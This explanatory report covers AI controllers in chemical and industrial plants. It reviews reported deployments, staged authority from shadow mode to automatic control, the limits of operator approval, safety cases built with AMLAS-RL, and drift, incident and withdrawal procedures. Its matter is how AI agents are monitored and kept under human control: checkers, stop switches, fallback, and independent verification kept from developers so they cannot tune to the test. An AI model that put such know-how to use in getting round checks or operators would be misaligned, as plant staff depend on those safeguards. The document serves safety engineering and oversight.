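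JSR's controller ran part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had adjusted two valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't cope with sudden changes in the weather. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese automation company that supplied the AI, reports that it trained the controller with reinforcement learning in a simulator, checked it against past and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. During the checks, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system. The AI then moved the valves directly for 35 days, with the plant's existing interlocks in place. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller.

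The latest of the three is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several agents using the same algorithm control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports that it trained and evaluated the agents with a simulator, then introduced them in three phases.

| | Google data centres | JSR, later ENEOS Materials | Aramco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Direct control of cooling | Direct control of two valves | Direct control of the acid gas unit |
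| Limits | A deliberately narrow operating range, checked twice | Liquid level within 5% of its target, plus existing interlocks | Safety functions of the existing control system; no ranges published |
| Duration | Nine months of published results | 35 days, then almost a year, then routine use | Not published |
| Reported result | Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% | 40% less steam than under manual control | 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the cleaning chemical), about 5% less power |
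| Who measured it | Google | The plant and Yokogawa | Yokogawa, before the detailed evaluation was complete |

No outside body confirmed these figures. Google and JSR compared the AI with how the same equipment had run earlier, so other changes since then could explain part of the gain. JSR's 40% is also relative to manual operation, which leaves more room for improvement than a well-tuned automatic control loop would. Some announcements contain no measured result. After a trial by the petrochemical company Borouge and Honeywell, WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) reported only a "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%.

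None of the three accounts reports how many commands the limits blocked or how often the fallback took over, which a safety reviewer would want to know first. Yokogawa says no problems occurred during the year-long trial at the butadiene plant. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a year without a failure is still compatible with an average rate of about three failures a year.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, one of them recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. His colleagues had no worries about the trial, since the plant had safety instrumentation and could return to normal control. But in a faster process, an operator who felt the need to ask permission might stop the AI too late.

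### Whether any language model controls a plant

The controllers at Google, JSR and Aramco are not language models. No company appears to have publicly reported giving a language-model agent standing permission to change the live controls of an industrial plant. The greenhouse runs described earlier were research experiments.

The closest case at a large facility is the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California. NVIDIA's *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley's X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track* describes an assistant that sends requests to Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, writes Python code, and helps to prepare and run experiments, either on its own or with a person in the loop. NVIDIA, which makes the chip the assistant runs on, claims that it cuts preparation effort a hundredfold. Running an experiment presumably involves changing some of the machine's settings, but an accelerator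 can shut off its beam almost at once, while a reactor full of reacting liquid can't be stopped that quickly.

Suppliers mostly don't let language models control equipment directly. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, Honeywell's control-room assistant warned operators an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). The agents that Emerson (2026) announced in December work with simulation and planning software. Rockwell's agents propose changes to controller programs, and engineers review and test the changes before production, according to iProUP's *Cómo la IA empieza a programar máquinas en fábricas*. SUPCON (2026), a Chinese automation company, advertises closed-loop optimisation, but with a model built for time-series data, which it distinguishes from language models.

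Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports plans for agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while staff keep control of critical decisions. However, *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (2026) calls it unacceptable to deploy these models directly in safety-critical settings, and proposes an architecture that validates their actions. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, write that the models perform poorly on specialised work partly because the task is hard to bound.

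A plant could have done it without any public report. Any engineer whose SCADA software accepts custom AI tools could write one that changes a setpoint, and the company would have no reason to announce it.

### From shadow mode to automatic control

A company can raise an agent's authority in steps and require evidence at each one. The table gives an illustrative plan for the reactor, in which the agent proposes one setpoint at the start of each batch.

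| Step | What happens to a proposal | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Software records it | 110 days without a dangerous proposal; the checker passes every test on the rig | A dangerous proposal restarts the count |
| Advice | An operator reads it and may enter it | 126 batches, half at the agent's setpoint, show a higher yield, and all meet the specification | A failed batch, or a proposal that an operator rejects as unsafe |
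| Approval of each command | The system sends it after an operator approves | Four weeks in which the checker, logs and stop switch all work on the live plant | An unexplained refusal by the checker, or a failed stop test |
| Automatic within limits | The checker alone decides | A review after eight weeks, before any extension | A trip, two fallback takeovers in a month, or any change to the model |

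The company needs its safety and quality approvals before the advice step, because from then on the agent's choices affect medicine that patients may take. Staff can easily overlook this if they think of advice as a continuation of testing.

The 126 batches come from a standard formula for comparing two averages. Suppose yields vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level:

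batches in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 1)² ≈ 63

Staff would choose at random which batches run at the agent's setpoint and which at 65 °C. At two batches a day, the comparison would take about nine weeks. A gain of half a point would take four times as long to detect.

A random comparison would be better evidence than most plants have published. Evonik, a German chemical company, gives operators in one butene process a dashboard with model-based recommendations. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use averaged 6% less after Evonik introduced the dashboard in late 2024. The figure comes from a journal paper by Evonik's researchers and is another comparison with an earlier period. Evonik has kept the models at the advice step for about two years because it is still developing automatic transfer of their results to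 the control system.

Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced that, in a separate pilot in Singapore, they would establish performance baselines and ways of measuring results while the AI only gives advice. Any later deployment depends on a review of the results and on Evonik's safety governance. The reactor's plan would benefit from the same approach, because agreeing on the measure early makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards.

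An agent's authority and operating range should not change at the same time. If the company moved the agent from needing approval to automatic control and widened its range from 62–68 °C to 60–70 °C in the same week, staff could not tell which change had caused a problem. Google kept the range narrow when it handed over control and planned to widen the range later.

An operator should also be able to return the agent to an advisory role or disconnect it at any moment, but giving it more authority should require a signed review.

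The plan would take about six and a half months to reach automatic control. The JSR project took longer, at 18 months from its start to the end of the 35-day run.

### Human approval as a safeguard

The safety of having an operator approve each command depends on how many commands there are. An agent that makes one proposal a minute requires 720 decisions in a 12-hour shift. If each takes 20 seconds, the operator spends four hours of the shift on them.

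Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* cites industry guidance, known as EEMUA 191, that an operator should receive no more than one alarm every 10 minutes in steady operation. That is at most 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift, a tenth of the number of proposals the agent makes. Alarms and proposals need different kinds of attention, but the same operator has to handle both.

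Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong in a way the checker can't detect, such as a temperature that doesn't suit a new supplier's raw material. Operators working two shifts a day would then receive an average of 1.44 wrong proposals daily. If they miss 1 in 10, the figure HSE assumes for responses to plant events, a wrong command gets through about once a week. If they miss 1 in 100, HSE's best figure, one gets through about every ten weeks.

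With one proposal per batch, the same error rate gives 0.73 wrong proposals a year, and operators who missed 1 in 10 would approve one about every 14 years. Almost all of the improvement comes from asking operators for approval less often. A company that wants a person to approve every command should therefore choose a task with few commands.

Experiments suggest that 1 in 10 may be optimistic when a usually reliable machine has already given an answer. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid that their other instruments contradicted. The students were not trained operators, but the finding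 is relevant to an operator who has already approved two hundred sensible setpoints.

Long use of automation can also weaken the skills that people need when it fails. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. In examinations without the aid, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the drop.

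Operators can also learn from an AI. Gamble and Gao report that Google's operators learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. Staff at the butadiene plant said they learned from watching the AI move two valves at once.

At the reactor, operators could keep practising choosing setpoints by writing down their own choice before they see the agent's. Once or twice a month, they could run a batch without the agent. Trainers could also plant wrong proposals in simulator sessions and count how many the operators catch. Planting them on the live reactor would be more realistic, but with one proposal per batch and one in ten planted, it would take five months to collect 30 planted proposals.

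Google and JSR both went from operators carrying out the AI's advice themselves to automatic control with limits, and neither reported a stage in between when operators approved each command with a click. For the reactor, the four-week approval step is a useful rehearsal of the live connection, but the company shouldn't count it as a layer of protection.

### The evidence file as a safety case

A reviewer needs to see how the evidence supports the decision, which test reports alone don't show. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI and describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a document or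 result that establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For example, the company may claim that no command from the agent can set the reactor above 70 °C. Its evidence is a test report in which the checker refused every setpoint above that limit. Its argument is that every command passes through the checker. The test report doesn't show this, so a reviewer would ask for a second piece of evidence, such as a network test in which the PLC refused connections from any computer other than the one running the checker.

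An argument can be weak even when its evidence is sound. For example, an agent's record of making no dangerous proposals in 110 days is too short to show that it won't make one this year.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's research agency CSIRO, give several reasons why safety cases are harder to write for AI. Developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it. They often have no settled right answer to test against, so they compare the AI with whatever it replaces. An outside supplier may also change the model after approval. The lack of a settled answer is less of a problem at the reactor, because the company has years of records from batches at 65 °C. The risk of a supplier changing the model is a strong reason to run it on the plant's own computers.

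#### AMLAS-RL

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for building such a case while a controller is being developed. The method, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS, an existing method for machine learning in autonomous systems, to reinforcement learning. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument. The right-hand column applies the stages to the reactor.

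| Stage | What the team produces | At the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned part of the system | The agent may choose only the setpoint, and must not make a cooling failure worse |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms that developers can build and test | The unreacted share stays below one third throughout the batch |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the training data, and plans for training, internal tests and verification | A simulator that can reproduce a runaway above 93 °C |
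| 4. Learning | The model, the reward function and a log of design choices | A reward that counts impurities as well as yield |
| 5. Verification | Tests by a separate team | Staged cooling failures that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of errors | The rig, shadow mode and the live trial |

In stage 3, a separate team writes the verification plan. The developers don't see it while they build the model, so they can't tune the agent to the test.

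Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal before running out of energy in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 500 general trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

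| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | General verification | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both general tests but failed two of the three requirements in the targeted one, so Imrie and colleagues recommended returning to stage 3 to re-evaluate the plans. An ordinary test with random starts would have hidden these failures among the successful missions.

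The passing results are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 1,000 trials, a measured 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57 to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the table reports averages, and many missions could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was 16. The published formulas for the mathematical check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. This is probably a writing error, because the results make sense, but at a real plant the reviewer would have to confirm which formula the team had used.

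#### A file for the reactor agent

Suppose the agent is a small neural network that the company trained, froze and runs on its own computer. The reactor is in the United States and holds enough toluene to come under the OSHA rule. The top claim is that, with this version of the agent connected, the risk of a ruptured vessel stays below the company's target of 1 in 100,000 a year and every batch stays within the approved process. All results in the table are illustrative.

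| Part of the file | Contents | Required by law | Only advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Study of the agent as a cause of overheating and of raw material building up; estimated rupture risk of 0.92 in 100,000 a year | A review of the safety impact | The numerical estimate |
| Envelope | 62 to 68 °C, one setpoint per batch, unreacted share below one third, batch time within the impurity curve | Written safe limits; staying within the approved process | The narrower range and the limit on unreacted material |
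| Checker tests | All out-of-range setpoints refused; correct response to a frozen probe, a lost signal and 30 staged cooling failures | Recognised good engineering practice for safety equipment | A separate checker; no law mentions one |
| Identity and logs | A separate identity for the agent; signed commands; each setpoint recorded with the model version | Batch records, with an audit trail if they are electronic | The separate identity and signatures |
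| Trial results | 110 days in shadow mode; 63 batches at the agent's setpoints averaged 89.1% yield, against 88.0% for 63 at 65 °C | Validation of the process and of the computer system | Shadow mode and the random comparison |
| Operators | Training complete; in simulator sessions, operators caught 28 of 30 planted errors | Training and updated procedures | The planted errors |
| Remaining doubts | A list with a responsible person and a date for each | No | Yes |

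The risk estimate uses the earlier figures of 0.1 overheatings a year from ordinary control failures and 0.01 from faults in the checker. With yearly tests of the trip, that put the risk 10% over the target. The company has therefore shortened the test interval to ten months, which lowers the trip's probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.0083:

0.11 × 0.0083 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0000092 per year, or 0.92 in 100,000

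This estimate is calculated as if operators catch none of the errors. They missed 2 of 30, but with such a small sample their true miss rate could be as high as 1 in 5.

The list of doubts matters most to a reviewer, because a file without any would suggest that nobody had looked for them. For this agent, the doubts are that 63 good batches show only that fewer than about 1 in 20 will fail, that the simulator has never been compared with a real runaway, and that the agent might not notice a temperature probe that drifts slowly. In a trial at the Swedish research institute RISE, AI agents supervised a simulated timber dryer whose moisture sensor gradually became inaccurate. None of the models identified the fault, no alarm sounded, and the simulated timber was damaged, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*.

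#### Who signs

| Signatory | What the signature means | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | The site manager accepts the remaining risk, after review by operations, maintenance and safety staff | Yes; OSHA's rule requires authorisation but lets the employer decide who gives it |
| Quality unit | The agent's batches follow the approved process | Yes, under medicines law |
| Independent assessor | The checker and the argument stand up to outside review | Not for this agent; EU law requires outside assessment of some learned safety components |
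| Regulator | The change is acceptable before it takes effect | Not within the approved limits; FDA would have to approve a major change, such as running at 72 °C |
| Insurer | The plant's cover continues with the agent connected | Not by law, but a policy may require notice of a significant change |

The law doesn't require the company to hire an assessor, but it would be wise to, because everyone else who signs before the trial works for the company that wants the extra yield. The assessor should be able to choose some of the tests and see the ones that failed.

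On this evidence, a reasonable reviewer would authorise the agent for eight weeks between 62 and 68 °C and refuse the full range. The safety claim depends mostly on the checker, the trip and the relief valve, and the evidence in the file supports it. The quality claim is weaker, so staff would test every batch for the impurity before release. The eight weeks would add 112 batches, for a total of 175. If none of these fails, the company will need about two more months to reach the 299 clean batches that would rule out a failure rate of 1%.

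If the company proposed a vendor-hosted language model instead, the reviewer should stop the review much earlier. The company could not freeze the version it had tested, and under the EU's draft Annex 22 it should not use the model to control a setpoint.

### After the agent is authorised

#### Model updates

Each new version of the model goes through management of change and returns to shadow mode. The old version can keep control while staff compare the two versions' proposals. Because 110 days of testing is longer than a quarter, a company that retrained every three months would have to test two candidates at once. Retraining less often would be more sensible. The company should also keep the old version ready to reinstall. Staff at the butadiene plant said they could go straight back to their current model if the new one they were building didn't work.

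That plant also shows why the file has to record versions. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after modifications during the maintenance shutdown. Its later account of the project describes a new, more stable version that started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both may be true in some sense, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether the almost year-long record belongs to one model or two. If there were two, the first one's 35 days can't be counted as evidence for the second.

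#### Drift

The plant can change while the model stays the same, for example when raw material comes from a new supplier, deposits build up in the jacket, or a probe ages. To detect these changes, staff need measurements that don't depend on the agent, such as a second probe, a monthly check of the jacket's cooling, and laboratory results for yield and impurity.

Staff can also track how often the checker refuses the agent's proposals. Suppose it refused 1 in 100 during the trial. With about 60 batches a month, staff would expect 0.6 refusals a month. If the refusal rate stayed the same, four or more would occur in only about one month in 300, so a month with four is a good reason to return the agent to an advisory role and look for the cause.

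Counting refusals would not reveal the fault in the RISE trial, because a drifting probe gives the agent and the checker the same wrong temperature. If the reactor's main probe read 2 °C low, the vessel would be at 70 °C when the probe showed 68 °C. A rule that disconnects the agent when two independent probes differ by more than 1 °C would catch this, unless both probes drifted together.

#### Incidents

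The company already has to investigate serious near misses and unexplained batch results. It should also investigate the agent's blocked commands, fallback takeovers and cases where an operator stopped the agent, even if no harm followed. Investigators need the exact model, its inputs and the checker's readings from the time of the event, so staff should save these before anyone restarts the software.

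Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities no later than 15 days after learning of it, or two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The reactor's agent may not be high-risk under the Act, but a learned controller that caused a blackout probably would be. The company should also tell the agent's supplier, if it has one, because other plants may be running the same model.

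#### Withdrawal

The authorisation ends on its stated date unless someone renews it. The company should withdraw the agent earlier if a doubt on the list turns out to be justified, if the supplier stops supporting the model, or if too few operators can still run the reactor without it. Staff then cancel the agent's permission, remove its network connection, restore the 65 °C setpoint and the old procedures, and keep the model and logs for as long as they keep the batch records.

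A company can also withdraw the agent after a successful trial. If the agent chose a temperature between 67 and 68 °C for nearly every batch, the company could validate a fixed setpoint of 67.5 °C, let the PLC hold it and disconnect the agent.
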